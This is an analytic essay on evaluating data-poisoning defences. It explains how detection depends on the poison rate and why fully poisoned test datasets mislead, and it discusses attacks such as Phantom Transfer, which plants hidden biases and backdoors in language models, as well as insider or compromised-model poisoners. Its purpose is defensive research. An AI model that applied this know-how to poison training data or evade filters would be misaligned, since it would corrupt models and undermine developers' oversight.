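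Direct evidence on broad attacks is limited. Zhang and colleagues planted false beliefs that persisted at a poison rate of 0.1%, but they tested only one rate and one dataset size, so their results cannot show whether a larger dataset would require more poisoned documents. Draganov and colleagues found that the success of their attack depends on the poisoned share of the data. For attacks of this kind, a fixed-percentage test stays relevant as datasets grow. Larger datasets make the percentage harder to reach for an outsider who can place only a fixed number of documents, but not for an insider who controls the whole dataset.

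### Shrinking an experiment without changing the attack

Most researchers cannot train on a full pretraining dataset, so they run smaller experiments. Suppose an attacker can place 250 documents in a dataset of 100 million, a poison rate of 0.00025%, and a researcher can train on only 100,000 documents. At the same rate, the smaller dataset would contain a quarter of one poisoned document, while including all 250 would raise the rate to 0.25%, a thousand times higher than in the real attack.

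If the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples, the researcher has to accept the higher rate for the attack to work at all. This justifies a high-rate test of a defence that repairs the finished model, provided the backdoor is about as strong as it would be at full scale. For a filter, the higher rate makes poison a thousand times more common among the examples it has to search, so the researcher should test the filter separately at a lower poison rate.

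The choice of attack should also suit how much of the training data the attacker controls. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed around control of just 1% of the data. Attackers adapt to such limits, so a low-rate attack is not just a high-rate attack with less poison.

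## How detection changes as the poison rate rises

Raising the poison rate can make detection easier, so a high-rate test is not necessarily a stress test. Contrast-based detectors often find a large group of poisoned examples more easily than a few, but some detectors do worse as the rate rises. The effect depends on how the detector calculates its scores, so it has to be worked out separately for each type.

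Most of the evidence is reported as AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector scores a random poisoned example as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 0% means that every poisoned example scores as less suspicious than every clean one. The calculation does not take the proportion of poisoned examples into account, so if the AUC differs between two poison rates, the detector's scores have changed.

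### Scores that ignore the rest of the dataset

If the attacker's method stays the same, a pointwise detector with a fixed threshold has the same true and false positive rates at any poison rate, but its precision falls as poison becomes rarer.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tests such a detector against an attack that hides poison in training data presented as a way to improve benchmark scores. The researchers used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure the perplexity of equal numbers of poisoned and clean inputs, and flagged improbable text as suspect. The poisoned inputs were more fluent than the clean ones. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, their median perplexity was 20.7, against 24.7 for clean inputs, and the filter caught 2.8% of the poison at a false positive rate below 5%. On the other two tasks it caught none. GPT-2 had not trained on the poisoned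 data, so the filter would do just as badly against the same poison at any other rate.

The researchers also tried flagging examples with high training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts each example's answer. Each loss is computed separately, but it still depends on the other poisoned examples, because the model had already trained on the poison for two epochs. It had learned the poisoned answers well, so their losses were low and the AUC was 2.9% or less on all three tasks. A model that had seen only a few poisoned examples might have learned them less well and given them higher losses. So unlike the GPT-2 failure, this one can't be assumed to carry over to a lower poison rate.

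An earlier study, *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), found the same divide when comparing detectors on CIFAR-10 with 1% to 10% of the images poisoned. Clustering, spectral and loss-based detectors were "quite sensitive" to the poison rate, while a detector that examines the frequencies in each image was more stable. The paper's own method, Cognitive Distillation, searches for the smallest part of an image that still produces the same output from the model. A fragment of the trigger is usually enough for a triggered image, so a very small part is suspicious. The method handles one image at a time but uses a model trained on the poisoned data, and its performance dropped slightly against four of the attacks at rates above 5%.

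Even with a truly pointwise score, detection can depend on the poison rate if the developer deletes a fixed share of the dataset instead of using a fixed threshold. Suppose the developer always deletes the most suspicious 5%. With a perfect ranking, this removes all the poison when 1% of the data is poisoned, but only a quarter of it when 20% is poisoned.

### How poison stretches the data

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced the Spectral Signatures defence. For each label, the method finds the direction in which the examples' representations vary most, then scores each example by its squared distance from the class average along that direction. The developer then deletes the highest-scoring examples. The method works only if the poison creates that direction, and some algebra shows when it does.

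Let e be the poison rate within the class, and let D be the shift, which is the difference between the average poisoned representation and the average clean one. The average of the whole class lies a fraction e of the way from the clean average to the poisoned average. The clean average is therefore e|D| away from it, and the poisoned average is (1 − e)|D| away. Weighting each squared distance by the size of its group gives the variance that the poison adds along the shift:

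(1 − e) × e²|D|² + e × (1 − e)²|D|² = e(1 − e)|D|²

The added variance is zero when there is no poison and zero again at 100%, because a fully poisoned class has only one group. It peaks at |D|²/4 when half the class is poisoned. At low rates it is almost proportional to the poison rate, so the signal is about ten times weaker when the rate is ten times lower.

Suppose the shift has a length of 4 and both groups have a variance of 1 along it. Suppose also that natural differences in brightness between photographs give both groups a variance of 2 along a perpendicular direction. If e is the poisoned fraction of the class, the total variance along the shift is 1 + 16e(1 − e). This exceeds 2 only when e(1 − e) is more than 1/16, so e must be between about 6.7% and 93.3%. Outside that range, the detector ranks photographs by brightness, which is unrelated to the poison.

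The table adds the AUC that would result, assuming normal distributions and a class large enough for chance to play no part.

| Poison rate (share of the class) | Variance along the shift | Widest direction | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.16 | Brightness | 50% |
| 5% | 1.76 | Brightness | 50% |
| 10% | 2.44 | Shift | 99% |
| 25% | 4.00 | Shift | 92% |
| 50% | 5.00 | Shift | 50% |
| 90% | 2.44 | Shift | 1% |
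| 99% | 1.16 | Brightness | 50% |

Detection goes from useless to almost perfect between poison rates of 5% and 10%, so a test at 10% would not reveal the failure at 5%. At higher rates, the AUC falls long before the poison stops dominating the variance. The signal is strongest at 50%, but the poisoned and clean photographs are then equally far from the class average, so their scores are indistinguishable. At 90%, the clean photographs are the outliers, and the developer would delete them.

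Tran and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends similarly on the poison rate. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and the poison rate is below 50%, their method reliably separates the groups whenever |D|² is at least 6σ²/e. With σ² = 2, the guarantee requires a shift of about 11 at a poison rate of 10%, and about 110 at 0.1%. Smaller shifts may also be enough, as in the example above, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

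Tran and colleagues planted a working backdoor in CIFAR-10 with 250 poisoned images, or 5% of one class, and the method often removed every poisoned image. As the algebra predicts, adding mislabelled cars to the cat class more than tripled the variance of the representations along their widest direction, while the variance along the next two directions changed much less. The real shift was evidently larger, relative to the natural variation, than the one in the invented example.

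A filter that deletes a fixed share of examples cannot remove all the poison once the poison exceeds that share. In *PiDAn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) ran Spectral Signatures on classes of 800 genuine photographs and 400 poisoned ones, and deleted the 15% of examples with the highest scores. If this quota applied to each class, the filter could delete at most 180 of the 1,200 photographs, so even a perfect ranking would have left 220 poisoned ones behind. Over ten experiments, it removed between 0 and 174 poisoned photographs. Some of these results reflect a poor ranking, but the best is close to the quota's limit.

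A developer can make the method more sensitive to rare poison by scoring examples along several wide directions at once, since the poison's direction may be only the fifth or tenth widest. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that summarise computer code. The study used three kinds of trigger, each at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and all nine attacks succeeded every time without a defence. It tried 28 versions of the detector against each attack, with between 1 and 50 directions.

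Earlier researchers' settings were not the best ones in two thirds of the cases. With one kind of trigger at a 5% poison rate, the attack succeeded every time after filtering with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time with the best ones. The detector needed fewer directions at high poison rates than at low ones, as one would expect from the algebra. A developer who tunes the detector on a high-rate test may therefore choose too few directions to find rare poison.

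### Clusters that are too small or too large

Clustering fails at both extremes for related reasons. K-means, a common clustering algorithm, splits the examples of a class into two groups and tries to minimise the average squared distance from each example to its group's centre. Separating the poisoned examples from the clean ones reduces this average by e(1 − e)|D|², the quantity derived above. Splitting the clean examples in half along their widest direction also reduces the average. For a normal distribution with variance 2, the reduction is 4/π, or about 1.27.

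In the example with a shift of 4, separating the poison at a rate of 20% reduces the average by 2.56, so the program finds the poison. At 1%, separating it would reduce the average by only 0.16. Dividing the photographs into bright and dark ones reduces the average more, so the program does that instead, and about half of the poison ends up in each group. In this example, the program switches between the two divisions at a poison rate of roughly 8%.

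A method that deletes the smaller group in a class, as PiDAn does, deletes the clean examples once poison is in the majority. If 490 of 1,000 examples are poisoned, a perfect split leaves the 510 clean ones, but if 510 are poisoned, the method deletes all 490 clean examples and keeps the poison.

An ordinary high-rate test can come close to this limit. If an attacker takes 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images from nine of the classes, adds a trigger and relabels them all as the tenth, the poison makes up 10% of the training set but 50% of the tenth class. A clustering or spectral detector that works class by class could fail such a test simply because the poison is no longer a minority of the class.

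PiDAn also shows how researchers used to play down failures at low poison rates. The method gives each class an anomaly index and treats the class as poisoned if the index is above 3. When there were 5% as many poisoned examples as genuine ones, the index was about 2, so the method missed the attack. Above 10%, the index passed the threshold for every attack. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might choose a lower rate, but argued that the attacks then became much less effective, with success rates of 65% on one dataset and 80% on the other. A backdoor that works 65% of the time is still a serious problem, and the 20-image attack by Lukas and Kerschbaum shows that a low rate need not weaken an attack.

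### Poisoned neighbours

Nearest-neighbour detectors work best when poison is rare. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) applied four of them to training data for CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They trained the model on about 2.3 million captioned images, some with a small patch as a trigger, then compared its representation of each image with those of a random batch of 2,048.

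The simplest detector, k-dist, measures the distance from an image to its 16th nearest neighbour. When poison is rare, a poisoned image has few or no similar images in its batch, so its 16th neighbour is far away. A second detector, SLOF, divides this distance by the corresponding distance for each of the 16 neighbours and averages the results. If a poisoned image is 10 units from its 16th neighbour, and each of its 16 neighbours is 2 units from its own 16th neighbour, the score is 5. A typical clean image scores about 1.

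As the poison rate rises, more of a poisoned image's neighbours are also poisoned. These images all carry the same trigger, so they lie close together, and each is about as far from its 16th neighbour as the others are from theirs. Their SLOF scores therefore approach 1, which makes them look clean. DAO, a refinement of SLOF, has the same weakness. The fourth detector, LID, measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. The table shows each detector's AUC at five poison rates, with the average number of poisoned images in a batch.

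| Poison rate (share of image-caption pairs) | Poisoned images per batch | k-dist | SLOF | DAO | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69.8% |
| 1% | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 102 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 205 | 95.4% | 63.0% | 64.9% | 1.2% |
| 10%, with 256 neighbours | 205 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |

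The researchers restored SLOF and DAO to nearly 100% by enlarging the neighbourhood from 16 to 256 (last row). With about 205 poisoned images in a batch, a poisoned image can have 16 poisoned neighbours but not 256, so the larger neighbourhood has to include clean images. It would presumably fail too at some rate above 12.5%, where a batch holds more than 256 poisoned images.

For these detectors to fail, poisoned images must have poisoned neighbours and also be packed closely enough to resemble an ordinary group of clean images. At poison rates of 1% and 5%, an average batch already contained more than 16 poisoned images, yet SLOF and DAO still ranked them almost perfectly. In a separate test, the distances between images shrank sharply as the researchers added more poison to a batch.

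Enlarging the neighbourhood did not help LID. Its AUC of 0.0% means that it scored practically every poisoned image lower than every clean one. Flagging low scores instead of high ones would make it a nearly perfect detector here. But the reversed detector would fail at a poison rate of 0.01%, where the poisoned images have the high scores, so a developer would need to know the poison rate to choose the right version.

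Huang, Erfani and colleagues call poison rates as high as 10% "unrealistic in practice" for datasets collected from the web, and the patch attack already worked every time at 0.01%. A researcher who tested SLOF only at 10%, with the default neighbourhood, would have rejected a detector that ranks poison almost perfectly at the lowest of these rates. SLOF is therefore a counterexample to the premise that a detector that fails on plentiful poison will also fail on rare poison, and it fails while poison is still far from the majority of the data.

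The sweep covers only one trigger. In the main experiments, which used a different image network and poison rates of 0.01% to 0.1%, SLOF's AUC ranged from 71% to 99% depending on the attack. A nearest-neighbour detector therefore does not always find rare poison easily, and its result at a 10% poison rate is a poor guide to whether it will.

Detection can reverse in the same way outside training data. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) studied language models that answer questions using retrieved passages, some of them poisoned. Two contrast scores had an AUC of 99.9% with one poisoned passage and 46% with five. A third score's AUC fell to 0%, and the researchers did not reverse the score because that would have tuned the detector on the attack they were testing.

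### Tools that inspect the finished model

Poisoned examples cannot hide one another from a tool that inspects only the trained model, and such a tool usually detects a backdoor more easily as the poison rate rises. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) studies several of these tools, including MMBD. For each class, MMBD searches for an artificial input that maximises the margin by which the model scores that class above the others. A backdoor tends to make this margin unusually wide for the attacker's class, so MMBD flags a class whose margin stands out.

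With little poison, the trigger may add too little to the margin for the class to stand out. Some clean classes also have distinctive features that produce wide margins on their own. Yang and colleagues' improved tool, MMBD-CSO, therefore changes the search to penalise inputs that resemble ordinary examples of the class, so that most of the remaining margin comes from the trigger.

The researchers ran their main tests at the lowest poison rate that still gave each attack a success rate of about 90%, because they considered this the hardest test for a detector. On CIFAR-10, these rates ranged from 0.1% to 5% of the images. They also repeated four attacks at 10%. The table shows how often each tool detected the backdoor and identified the right class. The results at the lower rates come from ten models per attack, with five runs on each.

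| Attack | Lower rate | MMBD, lower rate | MMBD, 10% | MMBD-CSO, lower rate | MMBD-CSO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 5% | 90% | 98% | 88% | 96% |
| Input-aware | 5% | 76% | 88% | 84% | 96% |
| Label-consistent | 5% | 30% | 78% | 76% | 100% |
| Bpp | 1% | 0% | 66% | 36% | 88% |

Both tools did better against every attack at a poison rate of 10%. The change was largest for Bpp, whose backdoor already worked 99.6% of the time at a rate of 1%, even though MMBD never found it at that rate. Detection could therefore still improve a lot after the attack had reached full strength, whereas in Lukas and Kerschbaum's CIFAR-10 experiments it had largely levelled off by then. The type of attack can matter as much as the poison rate, since MMBD found a simple patch trigger in 82% of trials at a rate of only 0.1%.

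Yang and colleagues note that the papers introducing the older tools used much higher poison rates and reported much better detection. UNICORN's published detection rate for a patch trigger was 95% at a 5% poison rate, but it found only 54% of such backdoors at 0.1%. For BTI-DBF, the detection rate fell from 100% to 72%. These comparisons are less reliable than the table because different researchers produced the two sets of figures. The 72% is also less impressive than it seems, because at that setting BTI-DBF flagged every clean CIFAR-10 model too. At a stricter setting, it cleared 40% of the clean models but found only 12% of the backdoors.

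More poison can also make inspection harder if the added poison serves a different purpose. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues kept mislabelled images with a trigger at 0.1% of the dataset and added images that carried the trigger but kept their correct labels. These teach the model to react to the trigger only when it appears on one chosen class. As their share grew from zero to 0.3%, the total poison rate quadrupled, but detection by MMBD-CSO fell from 96% to 46%. The attack success rate fell only from 92% to 89%. A rate sweep can therefore measure the effect of the amount of poison only if the ratio of mislabelled to correctly labelled trigger images stays the same.

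### What a high-rate result permits

A developer can use a high-rate test to draw conclusions about a low poison rate if they know how detection changes between the two. For a pointwise detector with a fixed threshold, a pass or failure at the high rate also holds at the low rate. For any other detector, the developer has to know whether the true positive rate, at a fixed false positive rate, rises or falls with the amount of poison. They can learn this from a sweep of poison rates on a smaller dataset or from an analysis of the method like the one for spectral detectors, although neither is certain to apply to a new attack.

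Detection performance must also change in only one direction over the whole interval. In the spectral example, detection fails at 1% of the class, is almost perfect at 10% and fails again at 50%. Someone who tested only at 50% could draw no conclusion about either lower rate. The next table applies to detectors whose performance steadily improves or steadily worsens between the low and high rates. A pass means the true positive rate reaches a level the developer chose in advance.

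| Result at the high rate | Detection improves as the rate rises | Detection worsens as the rate rises |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | No conclusion about the low rate. MMBD found most Bpp backdoors at 10% and none at 1%. | The detector will also pass at the low rate. |
| Fail | The detector will also fail at the low rate. | No conclusion about the low rate. SLOF did poorly at 10% and was almost perfect at 0.01%. |

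## What a fully poisoned dataset can and cannot test

Some researchers test defences on datasets in which every example is poisoned. Such a test can show whether a detector recognises a poisoned example from that example alone, but not whether it would tell poisoned from clean examples in a mixture. It also cannot show whether removing part of the poison would have helped, because the data left after filtering is still entirely poisoned.

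### The filters' results against Phantom Transfer

The main example is Phantom Transfer, an attack that trains a model on short, harmless-looking answers to ordinary questions to give it a hidden bias in favour of a person, country or religion. Draganov and colleagues tested it with four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom) on four language models. Their datasets are 100% poisoned unless they state otherwise.

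The researchers tried two kinds of filter. A word-frequency filter removes examples containing words that are unusually common compared with a reference dataset. An AI judge is a language model that reads the examples and flags suspicious ones. Each filter had an ordinary version, which used no information about the attack, and an informed version, which had more help than a real defender could expect. For the informed word filter, the reference was a clean dataset made in the same way as the poisoned one. The informed judge received a full description of the attack and its target. The researchers also had a model paraphrase every answer, and for comparison they deleted 10% of the examples at random.

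No filter flagged more than about 6% of the poisoned examples. The filters flagged similar shares of clean data, so they did little better than random deletion. The word filter reacted to harmless features such as code formatting. When the target was the United Kingdom, the informed judge flagged the answer "Tea. Rain." to a request for two examples of a liquid.

To measure attack success, the researchers asked each trained model 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country" and counted how often it named the target. The table gives averages over the 16 combinations of target and model.

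| Treatment of the poisoned data | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Random deletion of 10% | 56% |
| Word filter, ordinary | 52% |
| Word filter, informed | 53% |
| AI judge, ordinary | 53% |
| AI judge, informed | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | 36% |

Models trained on clean data almost never named the target. Random deletion probably didn't strengthen the attack, so a five-point difference between these averages is probably chance, and so is the informed judge's three-point reduction. Only paraphrasing made a clear difference, and even then the models named the target more than a third of the time.

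The same filters did much better against simpler attacks. Both kinds caught most of the poison in an older dataset whose harmful examples all contained an odd inserted word. The informed judge also caught every poisoned example in a dataset that used Israeli dishes to plant a backdoor, although the informed word filter caught none. In another test, a judge received the key to a code that hides answers to multiple-choice questions in innocent phrases. It flagged all 1,035 coded examples and none of 1,035 clean ones. That test was fairly easy because the clean examples were ordinary multiple-choice questions, which looked quite different from the coded ones. Still, these results make it unlikely that the filters failed against Phantom Transfer because they were badly built.

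The title of the paper's first version, from February 2026, called data-level defences "insufficient" against data poisoning. The title of the October revision says that poisoning "can survive" them. The newer wording suits the evidence better, since one attack that gets past a set of filters shows that they can fail, but not that they usually do.

### What carries over to lower rates

The informed judge's failure carries over to any poison rate because the judge reads each answer beside only a fixed description of the attack. This makes it a pointwise detector, although Draganov and colleagues call all their filters dataset-level because the filters look over many samples. Individual examples gave the judge almost no signal, and adding clean examples would not change that, so at a poison rate of 1% it would still flag about the same small share of the poisoned examples.

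The ordinary judge first reads up to 1,000 examples to identify suspicious themes, then checks each example against those themes. In a fully poisoned dataset, every example it reads is poisoned, compared with about ten in 1,000 at a 1% poison rate. The theme would probably be even harder to spot at the lower rate, although the judge could then compare poisoned answers with clean ones.

The word filter also depends on the rest of the dataset, but it compares the dataset with separate clean data. Suppose a word is three times as common in poisoned answers as in clean ones. In a fully poisoned dataset, the filter measures a ratio of 3. If only 10% of the answers are poisoned, the ratio is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.2. Apart from chance fluctuations, a word whose ratio is too low to be flagged at 100% will also go unflagged at 10%. A fully poisoned dataset is therefore the easiest case for this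 filter, and if the filter fails there, that is good evidence that it would fail at lower rates.

Individual examples still contain a weak trace of the poison, which the judges missed but a trained classifier could detect. The researchers trained the classifier on labelled examples to sort answers into five groups, one clean and one for each target. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the paper gives the classifier's accuracy as roughly 30% in one place and 40% in another. A real defender would rarely have thousands of labelled examples of an unknown attack, but the result suggests that better pointwise detectors may be possible.

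### Detectors with nothing to compare

At a 100% poison rate, contrast-based detectors have no clean examples to compare with the poisoned ones. A clustering program will still divide the data into two groups, but both will contain only poisoned examples.

Draganov and colleagues ran four detectors of this kind on some of their datasets: Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, its refinement SPECTRE, and Isolation Forest, which looks for examples that are easy to separate from the rest. None of them stopped the attack. The researchers mention no mixture of clean and poisoned data for these tests in their appendix on defences, so they presumably used the default of 100% poisoned data. If so, the detectors could not have succeeded, and their failure does not show how they would perform on a mixed dataset.

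The tests also took their representations from a general-purpose model that had not trained on the poisoned data, whereas these detectors usually use a model trained on the suspect data. The general-purpose model might place poisoned and clean answers close together even in an evenly mixed dataset, so a fair test would have to change the representations as well as the poison rate.

A fully poisoned dataset also cannot provide a false positive rate, because it has no clean examples to flag by mistake. In *Insider Training*, an earlier paper from the same team, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues marked the rate as not applicable for their fully poisoned datasets. For Phantom Transfer, the researchers measured it on separate clean data, which works well for a pointwise judge if that data resembles what a developer would filter in practice.

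Some filters flag many harmless examples when a dataset doesn't resemble the clean data used to set their threshold. In *Insider Training*, Draganov and colleagues set a word filter to flag 10% of clean data, then ran it on a harmless but unusual dataset of dangerous requests used to teach models to refuse. It flagged 77.6% of the examples. A second filter, which compares each example with its nearest neighbours in the suspect dataset and in a trusted one, flagged 13.6% at the same setting.

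Without clean examples, it can also be hard to tell why a filter flags an example. The neighbour filter flagged 16% of a fully poisoned dataset designed to make a model fond of turkeys, although its settings were meant to limit false positives to 1%. Some of those examples may have been flagged because they were short, since the trusted dataset consisted of ordinary, longer answers. Adding clean answers of the same length would show whether the filter was detecting the poison or just short answers. The informed word filter in the later paper avoids this problem because its reference dataset also contains short answers.

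### Why partial filtering goes unnoticed

Researchers often judge a filter by training a model on the filtered data and measuring attack success. This test can make a useful filter look worthless when the dataset is fully poisoned. Suppose a filter removes 50% of the poisoned examples and 5% of the clean ones. The table shows what remains of a dataset of 10,000 examples.

| Poison rate before filtering | Poisoned examples left | Clean examples left | Poison rate after filtering |
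|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 90% | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 4,750 | 34% |
| 10% | 500 | 8,550 | 5.5% |
| 1% | 50 | 9,405 | 0.5% |

At 10%, the filter cuts the poison rate almost in half. At 100%, the same filter has no effect on the rate, and neither would one that caught 99% of the poison. The general formula, where e is the poison rate before filtering, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, is

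poison rate after filtering = e(1 − t) / [e(1 − t) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

When e is 1, the second part of the denominator disappears and the result is 1 for any filter that leaves something behind.

Filtering a fully poisoned dataset reduces the number of poisoned examples. If a backdoor needs a fixed number of them, a filter could therefore be shown to work even at a 100% poison rate, provided it left fewer than the attack needs. But Phantom Transfer still works with far less data than the full set of about 52,000 questions. In one experiment, a model trained on only 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended questions went on to name Catholicism more than half the time. A filter that removed 90% of a 52,000-example dataset would leave about 5,200 poisoned examples, so the attack might still succeed.

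Draganov and colleagues deleted every example that the trained classifier did not label clean, which left between 4,266 and 11,965 examples, depending on the target. They then trained a model on the remaining examples, and the attack survived. But those examples were all poisoned, so we can't infer from this result how much the classifier would have helped with a mixed dataset. That would also depend on how many clean examples it discarded.

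This weakness matters less for the judges and word filters because the researchers also reported how many examples each filter flagged. A true positive rate of 6% and a similar false positive rate would leave the poison rate almost unchanged in any mixture. The main evidence that these filters failed is therefore their detection rates, and the high attack success rates after filtering add little.

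Paraphrasing must be judged differently because it rewrites examples instead of deleting them. It reduced the average attack success rate from 51% to 36%, so each rewritten example probably had a weaker effect on the model. In a mixed dataset, clean answers would also weaken the poisoned preference, and the two effects together might stop the attack. Paraphrasing's failure at a 100% poison rate is therefore weak evidence that it would fail at 10%.

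### The attack's strength follows its share of the data

An attack's success at a 100% poison rate would be better evidence about low rates if a fixed number of poisoned examples were enough for it to work, as seems to be the case for simple backdoors. To test this, Draganov and colleagues mixed poisoned answers favouring Catholicism with clean answers and trained the same model on each mixture. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers had the same effect as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, so doubling the number of poisoned answers did not strengthen the attack when the poison rate stayed at 40%.

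This experiment used one target and one model, on datasets of 5,000 or 10,000 examples, so the pattern may not hold at other sizes. The pattern does fit the attack's aim of shifting behaviour broadly, since clean answers counteract that shift. The attack was much weaker when half of the dataset was clean than when that half contained less effective poisoned answers.

*Insider Training* gives an idea of how much of a dataset an attack of this type needs to poison. Draganov and colleagues used an earlier version of the attack, with turkeys or the United Kingdom as the target, and varied the poison rate from 12.5% to 100%. They counted an attack as successful if the model named the target as its favourite at least 20% of the time, or chose it over an alternative at least 40% of the time. The fine-tuning attack needed a poison rate of about 75% to succeed.

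That figure was measured early in training, after roughly 8,000 examples. With fully poisoned data, the attack kept getting stronger as training continued, so a lower rate might be enough in a longer run. Even so, a threshold near 75% is far beyond what an outsider could reach, and testing only at 100% would not have revealed it.

Because the attack succeeds only above a threshold poison rate, a filter that fails at 100% poison can still stop the attack at a lower rate. Suppose a filter catches 70% of the poison and wrongly removes 5% of the clean examples. In a dataset that is 75% poisoned, it would reduce the poison rate to about 49%, where the attack did not succeed in the sweep. The same filter would not stop the attack in a fully poisoned dataset, because every remaining example would still be poisoned.

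The paper's second attack used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores that a grader gives its answers. It succeeded at a poison rate of 25%, which counts only the poisoned prompts that invited the model to talk about the target. The attacker also controlled part of the grading, so any answer that praised the target could earn a higher score, whichever prompt it came from. This gave the attacker more influence than 25% suggests, so the two attacks' thresholds are not directly comparable.

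### Evidence from mixed datasets

The researchers also tested filters on some of these mixtures. The table shows the share of poisoned examples that each filter flagged, followed by the share of clean examples it flagged in mixtures that contained any.

| Attack | Poison rate | AI judge | Word filter | Neighbour filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, turkeys | 100% | 4% | 2% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning, United Kingdom | 100% | 10% | 6% | 7% |
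| Reinforcement learning, turkeys | 25% | 19% / 0% | 32% / 1% | 68% / 1% |
| Reinforcement learning, United Kingdom | 25% | 7% / 3% | 11% / 1% | 6% / 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, United Kingdom, prompts from an existing dataset | 50% | 23% / 16% | 6% / 3% | 11% / 0% |

The filters did best against the turkey prompts at 25%, probably because those prompts often mentioned turkeys or related subjects openly, not because the poison rate was lower. The fine-tuning examples contained no obvious references to their target. Against the United Kingdom prompts, also at 25%, the filters did about as badly as they did at 100%. Isolating the effect of the poison rate would require using the same poisoned examples at every rate.

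The turkey result does show the effect of partial filtering. Of the dataset's 500 prompts, 125 were poisoned. At its measured rates, the neighbour filter would leave about 40 poisoned prompts and 371 clean ones, which would lower the poison rate from 25% to about 10%. The filters weakened this attack more than random deletion did. For the attacks that promoted the United Kingdom, random deletion appeared to help about as much as the filters, so Draganov and colleagues could not rule out that the improvement came from chance variation between training runs.

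Phantom Transfer includes one test that mixes 25,000 poisoned examples with 25,000 clean ones. It uses a backdoor version of the attack, in which the fondness for Catholicism appears mainly when the user's question mentions Reagan. The backdoor still worked after filtering by the informed judge and after paraphrasing. This is better evidence that the defences fail than the fully poisoned tests are, because a filter that caught half of the poison would have lowered the poison rate from a half to about a third.

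Testing on a fully poisoned dataset doesn't show how a defence performs at low poison rates. It also doesn't show whether the backdoor version of the attack depends on the share of poisoned examples, because the researchers measured that dependence on the version without a trigger. Clean examples that never mention Reagan may do little to weaken the backdoor, so it could survive more dilution than the version without a trigger.

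### When an insider controls the whole dataset

The main reply to these criticisms is that a 100% poison rate is realistic when the attacker is an insider or a compromised model that writes training data, as in *Insider Training*. Attack success after filtering is the right measure for a developer worried about these attackers, because removing half of a fully poisoned dataset leaves the rest fully poisoned and so does not protect against an attack that depends on the proportion of poisoned data.

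A test on a fully poisoned dataset matches the threat if the compromised source supplies everything the model sees at that stage of training. It doesn't if the developer combines several sources and the attacker controls one that provides 20% of the examples. At 20%, an attack that needs a larger share could fail without any defence, and a filter could make a real difference against an attack that barely works.

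A developer can also deliberately mix clean data into a poisoned dataset. Draganov and colleagues note that this can weaken the attack but requires enough trusted data. If a compromised model has written 10,000 examples, reducing the poison rate to 10% takes 90,000 trusted ones. If a filter first removes half of the poisoned examples, 45,000 are enough. A filter that seems useless on a fully poisoned dataset could therefore halve the trusted data the developer needs.

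## Which error rates carry over to rare poison

If a pointwise detector has a fixed threshold, its true and false positive rates carry over from a high-rate test to rare poison. Its precision falls as poison becomes rarer, so a larger share of the examples it flags are false alarms. Precision falls even faster if the true positive rate also drops at low poison rates, as it does for many contrast-based detectors.

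### How precision follows from the poison rate

Suppose a fraction e of the examples in a dataset is poisoned, and a detector flags a fraction t of the poisoned examples and a fraction f of the clean ones. In a dataset of N examples, it flags etN poisoned examples and (1 − e)fN clean ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two:

precision = et / [et + (1 − e)f]

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a flag given poison into the probability of poison given a flag. The table applies it to the invented detector from earlier, which has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%.

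| Poison rate | Precision | False alarms per poisoned example found |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 83% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 31% | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 4.3% | 22 |
| 0.01% | 0.45% | 222 |

When poison is rare, precision is approximately e × t/f, where e is the poison rate, t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate. A tenfold fall in the poison rate therefore cuts precision about tenfold. A higher true positive rate can do little to offset this, since raising it from 90% to 100% improves precision by only a ninth. Halving the false positive rate nearly doubles precision.

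Some other measures make a detector look better as poison gets rarer. At a poison rate of 0.1%, a detector that never flags anything classifies 99.9% of the examples correctly, and 99.9% of the examples it passes are clean.

Doctors use the same formula to interpret medical tests. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats a test's sensitivity (its true positive rate) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) as stable for practical purposes, while the chance that a positive result is correct depends on how common the disease is. But *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* reports that a test developed on hospital patients typically has lower sensitivity in general practice, where the disease is rarer. Similarly, an attacker who can place only 50 poisoned examples may disguise each one more carefully than one who places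 5,000, so even a pointwise detector might catch a smaller share.

### The base-rate argument in computer security

People often ignore how rare an event is when they judge an alarm, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows why this matters for software that watches a computer network for break-ins. Its example is a small network that logs a million records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day leave about ten records each, so only 0.002% of the records come from an attack.

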